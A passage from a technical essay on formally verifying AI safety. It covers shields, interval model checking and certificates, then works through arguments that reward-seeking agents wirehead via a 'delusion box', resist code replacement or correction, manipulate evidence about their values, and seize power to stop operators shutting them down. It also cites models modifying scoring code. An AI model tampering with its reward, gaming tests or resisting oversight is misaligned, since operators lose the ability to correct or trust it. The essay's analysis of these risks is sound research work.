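To get a bound below 1, somebody has to add an assumption, such as that the slip chance stays constant.

### Shields

A shield is a program placed between a learning agent and the world to restrict the agent's actions. Engineers normally compute it from known transition probabilities. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) compute one from estimates of those probabilities.

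They first sample every action in every state in a simulator and compute a range for each transition probability. They use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is much tighter for rare events than the interval from Hoeffding's inequality. If the robot slips 11 times in 1,060 trials, the upper limit on the slip probability at 99% confidence is about 0.021, compared with 0.06 from Hoeffding's inequality. The risk of the three-step crossing is then at most about 0.06 instead of 0.17.

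The method then calculates the worst-case risk of each action, assuming the probabilities take the most harmful values within those ranges. The designers set a budget, the highest probability of breaking the safety rule that they will accept. At each step, the agent may choose any mixture of actions whose average worst-case risk fits within the remaining budget. Suppose the budget is 0.05, the ledge has a worst-case risk of 0.06 and a detour has none. The agent may then take the ledge with probability up to 5/6. If there were no detour, no shield could meet the budget.

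Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any agent behind the shield stays within the budget in the real environment, both during and after learning, as long as the true probabilities lie within the estimated ranges. In their experiments, they chose ranges that contained all the true probabilities with 95% confidence.

The designers have to supply a finite list of the states that matter for safety, a formal rule that identifies violations, and the simulator. They also need to know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability a possible transition can have. Without either piece of knowledge, sampling can't prove that a transition is impossible, because a fall that never happened in a million trials might have a probability of one in ten million.

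Suppose there are 100 states and 4 actions, and no possible transition has a probability below 0.01. There are then 40,000 conceivable transitions. For 95% confidence overall, each range may be wrong with probability at most 0.05/40,000. If an action taken in a given state has always led to the same next state, the designers need 1,422 samples of it before they can conclude that it never leads anywhere else. Doing this for every action in every state takes about 570,000 samples.

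The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld with bombs and a Pac-Man game, with 10 to 20,000 samples per action in each state. The shields based on ranges met the required safety level whenever the researchers could build them, but with too few samples they sometimes couldn't, as in a slippery version of Pac-Man. Shields based on single best estimates often earned more reward, but frequently fell below the required safety level when samples were scarce. As the samples increased, the shields based on ranges earned almost as much reward as a shield computed from the true probabilities.

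These tests add little to the proof. Each safety figure is an average over three training runs, with 15 test episodes per run. An agent that broke the rule in 5% of episodes would have about a one-in-ten chance of completing all 45 without a violation.

Two related designs need less information in advance but leave more unresolved. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probabilities while the agent explores, so it doesn't need all the samples beforehand. It still assumes that the designers know which transitions are possible, and it lists balancing exploration and safety during learning as a challenge. *ProSh* (2025) describes a shield that needs no model of the environment. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned component called the backup critic, and the theory covers only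 deterministic environments, so it doesn't apply to a ledge where the robot slips by chance.

### Model checking with probability ranges

Engineers can also give the ranges directly to a model checker, which tests whether a property holds for every set of probabilities within them. The checker needs the same finite list of states, and an upper and lower limit on the probability of each transition.

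Whether the lower limit is zero can matter more than the width of the range. Suppose the robot patrols the ledge forever. If its slip chance is between 0.001 and 0.021, it will eventually fall with probability 1, wherever in that range the true value lies. If the range is 0 to 0.021, it might never fall. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that when a range includes both zero and positive values, verification becomes a kind of game against the world, and the checker needs a special type of automaton to track the property.

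A Clopper–Pearson range has a lower limit of zero whenever nobody has seen the transition happen. This will often be the case in safety work, since engineers worry most about transitions they hope never to see. The paper also derives probabilistic guarantees for ranges learned from samples.

Known structure can reduce the number of samples needed. In the ledge example, the engineers knew that all three steps had the same slip chance, so 1,060 trials were enough for all of them. Estimating each step separately, with the same margin and overall confidence, would take 1,280 trials per step, or 3,840 in total. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) uses such relationships between transition probabilities and reports much tighter estimates than separate ranges give. In this method, designers write the probabilities as formulas with unknown parameters.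 This is the parametric world model of the 2014 argument, and of the kinds of learned model, it seems to suit verification best.

### Learned certificates

A safety certificate gives every state a number, chosen so that checking single steps proves a bound on the risk over the whole future. Suppose a robot crosses a ledge in three steps, with a known 0.01 chance of slipping into a pit at each step. The positions before the three steps can have the values 0.0297, 0.0199 and 0.01, with 0 for the far side and 1 for the pit. The expected value after the first step is 0.99 × 0.0199 + 0.01 × 1, or 0.0297, so it doesn't rise there, and it doesn't rise at the other positions either. By a classical theorem, a non-negative quantity that never rises in expectation reaches 1 with probability at most its starting value. The robot's risk of falling is therefore at most 0.0297.

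But the check uses the slip chance. If the true chance were 0.06, the expected value after the first step would be about 0.079, and the certificate would fail. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) point out that earlier work on learned certificates assumes a known model, and they ask what is possible with only samples.

They study certificates that a policy reaches a target with probability 1. Such a certificate gives each state a rank that falls on average by at least some fixed amount per step until the policy reaches the target. In a simplified version of their main example, a robot waits in a room whose door opens with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. To have a 99% chance of seeing it open, the robot needs at least $\ln(0.01)/\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ samples, which is 4,603 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and about 4.6 million if $\varepsilon$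 is one in a million. Until the door opens, the robot can't tell it from a locked one, so no number of samples fixed in advance is enough to check a certificate.

Akshay and colleagues conclude that learning a certificate is impossible for the same reason. That is less convincing in this example, because a rank of 1 inside the room and 0 outside is a valid certificate for any $\varepsilon$ above zero. A learner could guess it without taking any samples, but couldn't find out whether the guess was right.

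Their positive result again assumes a known minimum probability $p_{\min}$ for every possible transition. They estimate a model from samples and calculate the expected number of steps to the target from each state. These expected times are a valid certificate for the estimated model, with a margin of 1, because they fall by 1 on average with each step. The certificate remains valid in the real environment if $B\eta$ is below 1, where $B$ is the longest expected time and $\eta$ is the estimated model's total error over all transitions. Even if the target is at most three steps away and $p_{\min}$ is 0.01, their procedure requires a total error below about $2\times10^{-8}$.

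The table shows four of their seven test cases. The certificate was also valid in the other three, though the theory could not guarantee this for one of them.

| Test model | Total error $\eta$ | Longest expected time $B$ | Guaranteed margin $1-B\eta$ | Actual margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.010 | 5.0 | 0.950 | 0.998 |
| Chain of states | 0.010 | 15.7 | 0.843 | 0.997 |
| Cycle with 1% progress per step | 0.0167 | 200 | −2.333 | 0.500 |
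| 100 states | 0.010 | 10,666.7 | −105.667 | 0.958 |

A certificate is valid whenever the actual margin is positive, so the guarantee is far too pessimistic when progress depends on a rare transition. But calculating the actual margin requires the true probabilities, which a verifier doesn't have. The researchers also created each "true" environment by slightly altering the estimated one. The tests therefore show that these certificates can remain valid despite small errors in a model, but not how many samples are needed to make the errors that small.

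This kind of certificate also can't exist if the environment contains a pit, because it requires the robot to reach the target with probability 1 from every state, including the bottom of the pit. The earlier certificate for the ledge avoids that problem because it bounds the risk of falling, but checking it requires knowing at least an upper limit on the chance of slipping.

### Checking the agent again after it learns

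One can restrict the agent's actions instead of modelling the world, and check that the agent still obeys the restriction after learning. Gordon took this approach with finite-state plans. Muehlhauser and Hibbard cite Gordon's 2006 chapter, *Assuring the Behavior of Adaptive Agents*.

Her article on adaptive agents uses the running example of a planetary mission with a lander and two rovers. One rover collects samples far away and hands them to the other, which carries them to the lander. Each machine has a plan with a few states, such as "collecting" and "delivering", and rules for moving between them. When conditions change, a machine adapts by altering these rules. The machines react to each other, so a change to one plan can break a property of the whole team. The agents therefore have to check the combined plan.

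Such a check can be slow, and a rover may need to act quickly. For the changes that she couldn't prove safe in advance, Gordon therefore developed methods that recheck only the part of the plan that a change could affect. In her tests, one of them was up to half a billion times faster than checking from scratch. When a check fails, the checker produces an example of the violation, which the agent can use to choose a different change. Gordon leaves methods for repairing plans to future work.

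The method needs no transition probabilities because the properties concern sequences of actions, but this is also its main limitation. Gordon takes the name "Asimovian" from Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not harm a human, but says the law is too general to test and must be made specific, like "Never delete a user's file". For the robot at the pit, an engineer could verify the rule "never step onto the ledge" after every change to the robot's plan, but only if someone knew about the pit and wrote the rule.

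### Recovering a world model from an agent

Some agents have no explicit world model for a verifier to examine. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that in some cases one can reconstruct a model of the environment just by giving the agent different goals and watching what it does.

If the pit is a shallow ditch, the robot can climb out and try again. An experimenter can then ask it to take the risky step 100 times and to announce, through its first action, whether it will aim to slip at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. A competent robot chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. If $r$ is 0 and slips are common, it chooses "more than $r$". As the experimenter raises $r$, the robot eventually switches to "at most $r$". If it switches when $r$ is about 30, the chance of slipping is about 0.3. Repeating this for every transition gives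 a complete model.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules never change, that the agent sees the full state, and that every state is reachable from every other. The agent must accept goals consisting of up to $n$ stages, and achieve each with at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible probability. If $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat P$ is the reconstructed one, then

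$$|\hat P - P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an agent that achieves goals of up to 101 stages with at least 90% of the best possible probability, the error is at most 0.068 when $P$ is 0.3. When $P$ is 0.01, the limit is 0.015, so the reconstructed slip chance could be zero. To guarantee an error of at most 0.001 in that case, the agent would have to be equally good at goals with about 22,000 stages. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent, or one that plans only a limited distance ahead, may not need to learn rare transitions.

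They tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about these agents. Even so, the average error was low, and as the agents learned to achieve longer goals, it fell at about the rate the theorem would suggest.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The agent may act randomly, as long as $\delta$ is below 1/2, and it does not need to see the full state. He also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough. Every state must still be reachable from every other.

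A verifier can check the reconstructed model because it is a table of transition probabilities with error limits, the input that a model checker for probability ranges takes. But to know the error limits, the verifier has to know $\delta$, which compares the agent with the best possible policy in the true environment. Finding that policy would normally require the model that the verifier is trying to reconstruct. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so it doesn't cover an environment with an inescapable pit.

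Richens and colleagues see the result as useful for safety because the reconstructed model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. That is encouraging for common events, but a safety case often depends on rare ones, for which the error can be large compared with the probability.

They also conclude that no general agent can avoid learning a world model. This is consistent with AIQI, the agent that has an optimality guarantee but never predicts an observation, because the theorem applies to agents that can pursue many different goals on request, and AIQI pursues a single reward. AIXI in its usual form also pursues a single reward, so the theorem doesn't give a verifier a way to extract a model from its behaviour.

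### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed building AI systems around this kind of verification. Their approach has three parts: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The system can be an opaque neural network, because anyone can check the proof without understanding the network.

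At the ledge, the world model would contain the three steps and the slip chance, and the specification might require a risk below 5%. The verifier would approve the crossing if the model's slip chance were 0.01, but reject it if the model gave a range that went up to 0.06. An uncertain model can still support a valid proof as long as its range includes the true value, but too much uncertainty makes the system useless.

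Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that we should not expect strong guarantees about what AI systems do in the physical world. Nobody has detailed enough models of biology or human behaviour, or the data to fill them in. Widening the model's ranges doesn't fully answer this objection, because the model may leave out a danger. If it has no state in which a ledge collapses, then allowing any chance of slipping from 0 to 1 still doesn't cover a ledge collapsing under a robot that is standing still.

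Richens and colleagues point out that AI systems can already solve some prediction problems in fields that people can't yet model, so people may build capable agents before they have the models needed to verify them. They suggest extracting the models from the agents, but for the reasons above, this currently works only in small and forgiving environments.

By 2026, researchers were developing several parts of the programme separately. Alessandro Abate, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, also worked on the shields with probability ranges and the parametric method. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple had set up the Safeguarded AI programme, funded Cifuentes's paper and some of the work on shields. These methods produce guarantees about environments that engineers could only sample, which the techniques available in 2014 did much less well. But each method depends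 on a finite model, or on a finite abstraction that people have supplied. The objections are therefore strongest against a guarantee for a general agent in the open world, and weakest against one for something like a warehouse robot, where engineers can list the states and run the trials.

### Rice's theorem

Another objection is that computer science has already proved this kind of verification impossible. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. A property is behavioural if it depends only on what the program computes, not on how its code is written.

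No algorithm can correctly decide, for every robot, whether it will ever walk off the ledge. For any program $P$, we can build a robot that stands still while running $P$ one step at a time and walks off the ledge if $P$ finishes. This robot is safe exactly when $P$ runs forever. An algorithm that judged every robot correctly could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

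The theorem rules out a universal checker that always answers and is never wrong, but it doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. A robot programmed only to stand still is safe, and the aircraft checks with AJPF were valid proofs about a much more complicated program. A checker can also avoid the problem by sometimes answering "don't know", as long as its other answers are correct. Its users can then refuse to run anything it doesn't approve.

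Designers can also restrict the kinds of program they write. Gordon's plans have finitely many states, so a search through all the states always ends. The same is true in principle of any program with a fixed amount of memory and finitely many possible inputs at each step. But even 300 bits of memory have about $2\times10^{90}$ possible settings, so the practical obstacle for such programs is the size of the search rather than Rice's theorem.

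Requiring every calculation to stop isn't enough. A robot could, after $t$ steps of history, run $P$ for $t$ steps and walk off the ledge if $P$ has finished. Each decision takes a limited time, but whether the robot ever walks off still depends on whether $P$ halts.

A better approach is to design the agent so that the proof is possible, as with the earlier limit on steering commands. The robot's program only needs a last line that replaces "step onto the ledge" with "stand still". Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it is about arbitrary programs and the designers can choose which program the robot runs.

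The theorem also covers only programs, not the environments they run in. Even with a perfect program checker, the engineers could learn only which commands the robot will give after each history. Before letting it cross, they would still have to find out how often it slips.

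## Arguments about whole classes of agents

Rice's theorem rules out a perfect checker for arbitrary programs, but researchers can still draw conclusions about every program of a particular form. For example, if an agent always takes the action with the highest expected reward, and it expects more reward from action A than from action B, researchers can tell without reading its code that it won't take B. Exploratory engineering, which Muehlhauser and Hibbard proposed, applies this kind of reasoning to safety.

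The main example is wireheading. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a lever that sent current to the reward centre of the brain. The rats pressed it repeatedly, even instead of eating. A machine that maximises a reward signal might do much the same if it found a way to control the signal.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this by placing a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world, which they call the inner environment. The box runs a program that the agent chooses as part of its action:

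$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

Here $o^e_t$ is the observation that the inner environment sends at step $t$, $d_t$ is the agent's program, and $o_t$ is what the agent receives. At first the program passes everything through unchanged. The box stands for anything an agent might do to its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

Ring and Orseau consider four agents based on AIXI. All four learn and plan in the same way, but they value different things.

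The *reward-seeking* agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it can program the box to replace the reward with 1, the maximum. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the reward per step it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$, and not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent therefore uses the box if $P$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, which is 2/3 when $\bar r$ is 0.5. It may also use the box at a lower $P$, because these bounds assume that if there is no box, the agent gets nothing when it tries to use one and the maximum reward when it doesn't try. If a failed attempt doesn't reduce its reward, any positive $P$ is enough.

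The *goal-seeking* agent gets a utility of 1 for reaching a goal once, and the value halves with each step of delay. It recognises the goal by its observations, which it can fake. Suppose the goal takes ten steps to reach, but three faked observations would look like success. By Ring and Orseau's argument, the agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or 1/128, if not sooner.

The *prediction-seeking* agent gets utility for each observation it predicts correctly. Once it believes the box exists, it can program the box to output something predictable, such as endless zeros. It also learns about the box sooner than about the rest of the world. If the true environment has a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$, the agent may make about 1,000 mistakes before it can predict that environment well. If all environments with a box have a combined weight of $2^{-30}$, it needs only about 30 mistakes to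 become confident that there is a box.

The *knowledge-seeking* agent is designed to rule out as many possible environments as it can. It learns nothing about the inner environment from data its own program produces, so it has no lasting use for the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

That recommendation seems premature. Their knowledge-seeker looks for observations it considers improbable, much like the entropy-seekers that stayed with a source of noise in Aslanides's experiments. It might ignore the box and still watch coin flips for its whole lifetime. Knowledge-seekers also ignore reward, which is why the one in the earlier comparison went straight through the locking door.

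Ring and Orseau are careful to call most of their results "statements" and support them with "arguments" rather than rigorous theorems and proofs. Their statement about the knowledge-seeker is only that a version that already knows the true environment won't use the box consistently. They expect the learning version to behave similarly. Muehlhauser and Hibbard's summary, that the 2011 paper "showed" that some classes of agents will wirehead, is therefore a little too strong. But the argument about the reward-seeker is so simple that a formal proof would add little beyond a precise statement of what the agent believes.

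### Agents with something to lose

Ring and Orseau's second model suggests why an agent that does nothing except receive a fake signal might become harmful as well as useless. They make the agent's code part of the environment, where other things can read and change it. They also define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step where its original code is intact and 0 otherwise.

They then consider a special case in which the only possible replacement for the reward-seeker's code is a "simpleton" program that always sets the displayed reward to 0. The reward-seeker can get a reward of 1 from the box as long as its own code is running, and gets 0 if the simpleton takes over. The survival agent has the same utilities, so the two agents have the same best policy.

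The reward-seeker needs to fake only the reward, so it can keep watching for threats. The other two agents that use the box have to replace the whole observation, so they can no longer see threats. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeker might first look for a safe state, which it could reach by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

The equivalence depends on what the replacement program does. If the environment swapped the agent's code for another program that also kept the reward at 1, a pure reward-seeker would have no reason to resist. People who switch off a malfunctioning machine are unlikely to install such a program, so the special case is probably more relevant.

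### Would the agent ever find the box?

In a footnote, Ring and Orseau assume that the learning agent has already explored and that it assigns the box as high a probability as they need. This is a big assumption for a Bayesian agent, which may stop exploring too early.

Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step by doing its task, has a discount factor of 0.99, and suspects that some action would let it set its own reward to 1 per step. If it would lose only one step's reward by failing, it tries the action when it thinks the probability of success is above 1/101, as it would with the right-hand lever. If its operators would switch it off permanently after a failed attempt, the probability must be above 1/2, as it was for the locking door. An agent with a dogmatic prior might never try the action.

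This ignorance is not a reliable safeguard, because it depends on weights that the designer can't easily inspect. The ignorance also disappears if the designer fixes the exploration problem. If the agent can always reach a box that gives a reward of 1 at every step, the best policy gets 1, so a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must eventually use the box, or something that gives as much reward, nearly all the time.

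So Inq, the inquisitive learner, would eventually wirehead with probability 1 in such a world, while AIXI might keep doing its task because it never found out that it could wirehead. The footnote's assumption isn't needed for agents like Inq. This conclusion shares the usual weakness of these theorems, which don't specify how long it takes.

### Value learners

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) makes a similar argument about whatever produces an agent's reward. As Muehlhauser and Hibbard summarise it, AIXI-like agents will in general locate and modify the parts of their environment that generate reward. If a person presses a reward button after each success but forgets one time in ten, the agent would get more reward from a machine that presses the button every time.

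Dewey's proposed solution is an agent called a value learner, which receives no reward. It is uncertain about which utility function it should maximise and treats its history as evidence. *Value learners & wireheading*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how it chooses an action. In symbols, it picks the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_{h'} P(h'\mid h,a)\sum_{U} P(U\mid h')\,U(h')$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $h'$ is a possible complete future history, and $U$ is a possible utility function. The agent judges each future by the utility functions that would be probable if that future happened. The designers have to supply $P(U\mid h')$, the rule for what counts as evidence about values.

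Suppose a household robot makes excellent tea and mediocre coffee. Tea is worth 1 if its owner wants tea, coffee is worth 0.5 if the owner wants coffee, and the wrong drink is worth 0. The robot starts with a probability of 0.6 that the owner wants tea. Asking a fair question and then making the right drink has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8.

The robot could also ask a leading question, to which the owner will always answer "tea". If the designers' rule counts every answer as true, asking this question has an expected utility of 1, so the robot asks it. If the rule counts such an answer as uninformative, the probability stays at 0.6. Making tea then has an expected utility of only 0.6, and the robot prefers the fair question.

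Under the good rule, the robot's expected probability for tea after the answer is 0.6 whichever question it asks, as with Bayesian weights on environments. The bad rule lets the robot raise that expected probability just by choosing its question. So although a value learner has no reward signal to seize, it may be able to manipulate its evidence instead.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that learning values differs from learning facts, because the agent already has values while it learns, and those values may give it a reason to manipulate the learning process. He writes that this problem can be fully solved for agents with probability distributions over utility functions, but that this case may be too restrictive.

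According to the LessWrong post, an agent that uses a simple approximation of its values may see later changes in that approximation as unwanted drift. It would then have a reason to stop itself from learning, even though it was designed to learn.

### Utility defined on a learned model

Hibbard's solution keeps a single utility function but changes what it refers to. Muehlhauser and Hibbard list three conditions under which an agent avoids wireheading: the agent has some foreknowledge of a stochastic environment, it uses a utility function instead of a reward, and that utility function refers to its internal model of the environment. The details are in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). The agent learns a model $q$ from its history and calculates

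$$u(h)=\sum_{z} P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

where $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states. The utility function $u_q$ assigns values to those states, and the agent averages over the ones it considers possible.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment contains a switch that is randomly set to on or off every fourth step and stays there until the next reset. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its latest guess matches the switch. It can observe the switch, but it can also use a delusion box to overwrite the observation.

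Hibbard's agent compares its guess with the position of the switch in its model. If the utility function used the *observed* position instead, the agent could fake a perfect match every time. By watching the switch, the agent can guess right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it always uses the box, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. So it leaves the box off, at least often enough to see the switch.

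That qualification matters because the agent needs to look only once after each reset. On the other steps, an observation adds nothing, so the agent is indifferent to using the box. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, the agent could stop looking once it had an accurate model. This is why the first condition mentions a *stochastic* environment. In his other example, the variable the agent needs to track has a 1% chance of flipping against the pattern at every step, so the agent always has some reason to keep looking.

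The same condition requires foreknowledge because the designers write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. They have to describe the thing they care about, and the agent has to find something in the model that fits the description. Hibbard's example is a utility function that assigns 1 when a particular person, John Smith, is healthy. The agent must find both John Smith and his health in its model. Hibbard assumes that some algorithm can do this and doesn't discuss how. He says a model-based utility function is impossible if the designers know nothing about the environment.

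The agent's world model also has to be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard imagines mistaking a pistol on the table for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair. He calls such failures serious and much simpler than wireheading. More exploration would often prevent them, but exploring can also be dangerous, as when someone picks up the pistol to find out what it is.

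### When the hypotheses use other terms

Hibbard's agent describes the world with networks of on-off variables, and he argues that the simplest network that fits the data will very probably have the right structure. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, which may contain no such variables.

Suppose the designers want a door to stay open. One program in AIXI's mixture stores a bit that is 1 when the door is open. Another counts how many times the door has moved since it was closed, and an odd count means the door is open. Both programs predict the same percepts. A utility function that assigns 1 whenever the door bit is 1 works for the first program but can't be applied to the second, which has no such bit. A designer who had seen the second program could add a translation, but AIXI's mixture contains infinitely many programs, and nobody will look at most of them.

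The description might also fit the wrong thing. A third program could store both the door and its image in the agent's camera. If the agent attaches its utility to the image, it has a reason to tamper with the camera, which is the delusion problem again. For the same reason, a result about one utility function may not hold for another. Hibbard's agent ignores the box because its utility depends on the switch itself, but an otherwise identical agent would use the box if its utility depended on the displayed position.

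One reply is to define utility on histories rather than on models, because every hypothesis predicts the same kinds of observations and actions, whatever its internal states are. Wyeth and Hutter let AIXI's designer assign a utility to every possible history, including histories that end, and prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous. Roughly, this means that two histories must have nearly equal utilities if they share a long enough beginning.

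Their example of a task with no optimal policy has no discounting, and the agent can collect a single reward of $1-1/t$ at any step $t$. The reward is 0.99 at step 100 and 0.999 at step 1,000. Whatever step the agent chooses, a later one would be better, but an agent that always waits gets nothing, so no policy is optimal. Ordinary discounting prevents this because rewards in the distant future can hardly change the total.

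The designer also has to decide what happens when a hypothesis stops making predictions. One option is to treat this as the agent's death and assign a utility to the history that ends there. If every step gives a reward of −1 and the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, living forever is worth −1 but dying after the first step is worth −1/2, so the agent would rather die. Wyeth and Hutter also study a pessimistic rule, which gives an unfinished history the lowest utility of any possible continuation. Under that rule, dying early is also worth −1, so the agent gains nothing by it. The pessimistic rule also makes the agent's value somewhat easier to approximate by computer, though Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that ignorance by itself justifies pessimism.

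These results show that a history-based agent is well defined, but not that anyone could write a good utility function for it. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker has a utility function on histories, and it fakes its success. Hibbard's utility is also a function of the history, since the agent calculates its model from what it has seen and done. The reply therefore doesn't remove the need to say what a door is. It lets the designer choose a different function for each purpose, but writing that function still involves the hard part of Hibbard's proposal, which is matching a description to a learned model.

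### Agents that can rewrite themselves

An agent that cares about the real switch might still change itself into one that doesn't. Hibbard proved that it won't if it changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove their results without that condition.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, it can submit a command that resets its utility function so that every situation is worth 1. Suppose it wins 60% of its games and would win none after the change, because every move would then have the same utility. Whether it submits the command depends on how it evaluates the future. The numbers in this table assume the 60% win rate.

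| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow later | Value of playing on | Value of the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either current or future policy | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | Its current one | Its current policy | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | Its current one | The policy it will have then | 0.6 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent resets itself. The ignorant agent doesn't realise that the reset will change how it plays, so it is indifferent to resetting and might do it by accident. The realistic agent keeps playing. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original utility function. They admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since these agents maximise exactly the quantity that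 measures performance. Designers can still use the theorem to see which of three similar-looking formulas to avoid.

Everitt and colleagues' result covers only changes to the agent itself, so the chess agent might still alter the chessboard program to report wins that never happened, as with the delusion box. They also assume that the agent knows what each self-modification would do, and they name learning about this as the next step for research.

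The theorem also requires exact optimisation. Suppose a realistic agent with a discount factor of 0.99 accepts any action whose value is within 0.01 of the best, much as the limit-computable version of AIXI accepts actions within its own small margin. The agent could replace itself with a program that behaves perfectly for 459 steps and then follows any policy at all, because everything after that point is worth less than 0.01 to it.

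Even a perfect realistic agent causes problems for its designers. If they made a mistake in its utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If it learns its values by changing its utility function, it may rewrite itself to stop learning. Everitt and colleagues add that it may also remove its own exploration rule, because Thompson sampling and random exploration usually lower expected utility. The guarantees for agents designed to explore enough hold only if that rule stays in place.

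### Power over the source of reward

A later argument extends the concern from seizing the reward signal to seizing power. Wyeth and Hutter cite a 2022 paper by Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, for the view that AIXI would seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they gave it.

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 earns 0.5 per step from its task and could tamper with its reward to get 1 per step. If people have a 1% chance of noticing and shutting it down at each step, tampering is worth about 0.503, barely more than the task. If the agent could first prevent anyone from interfering, tampering would be worth 1. Most of the agent's potential gain therefore comes from removing people's power to stop it.

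This reasoning relies on several assumptions. The agent has to consider the hypothesis that reward comes from the signal itself and not from doing the task well, although its past experience fits both explanations. It must give that hypothesis enough weight to act on it or test it, which again raises the problem of exploration. It must also be able to secure its reward against the people around it at an acceptable risk. A critic can reject the conclusion by denying any of these assumptions. The last is probably the weakest, because AIXI's definition does not specify how much power its actions would give it in the real world.

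A reward-seeker need not have this incentive. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) review the arguments that AIXI would seek arbitrary power, then construct an agent meant to be an exception. It learns to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor while relying on the mentor less and less. Under a further formal assumption, which they test empirically, its world model eventually includes the fact that nothing it does to the outside world will affect its reward, so it has no incentive to interfere there.

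The word "eventually" is again important. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) proves a guarantee of the same type about reward: with probability 1, for any fixed amount, the agent falls short of its mentor by more than that amount in only finitely many episodes. A finite number of bad episodes is tolerable in the long run when only reward is at stake, but one might be enough for an agent to seize control if it still believes it could gain by doing so. Even so, the construction shows that "reward-seeking agents seek power" is too broad as a theorem, because the result depends on what an agent can affect and what it comes to believe about that.

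### From a class to a particular system

These arguments predict what an ideal agent would tend to do, given its goals and beliefs, but they don't certify any particular system. A model checker ran the simulated aircraft's program and found the fuel reading that the program had failed to delete. No theorem about reward-seekers would have found that error. The aircraft checks didn't show what a learning agent would do if it could rewrite its own sensor reports, because the aircraft's program had no such option and no reward to fake.

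It is also uncertain which real systems belong to these classes. *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, a peer-reviewed paper, sets out and rejects a common argument that advanced AI will have to act as if it maximises expected utility, because others could exploit it if it didn't. For instance, an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the item it started with. The paper still finds the way the argument fails instructive for modelling advanced AI. If the argument does fail, avoiding exploitation isn't a sufficient reason to treat a future system as a member of Ring and Orseau's classes. Its designers may still make it one by training it to plan for reward, but this has to be established separately.

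Trained systems sometimes behave as these arguments would suggest. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent models had raised their scores on some of its tasks by modifying the scoring code or finding the answers used to check their work. This shows that such shortcuts are a practical problem, but it doesn't prove the delusion-box argument. Training can reinforce a shortcut because it happened to score well, even if the system has no model of its own reward or plan to control it. A system that doesn't cheat wouldn't refute the argument either, because it may not have found the shortcut or may not be a reward maximiser. A more direct test would be to give a system a way to change its reward signal, check that it understands what this would do, and see whether it makes the change. Aslanides could do this with his far simpler agent.
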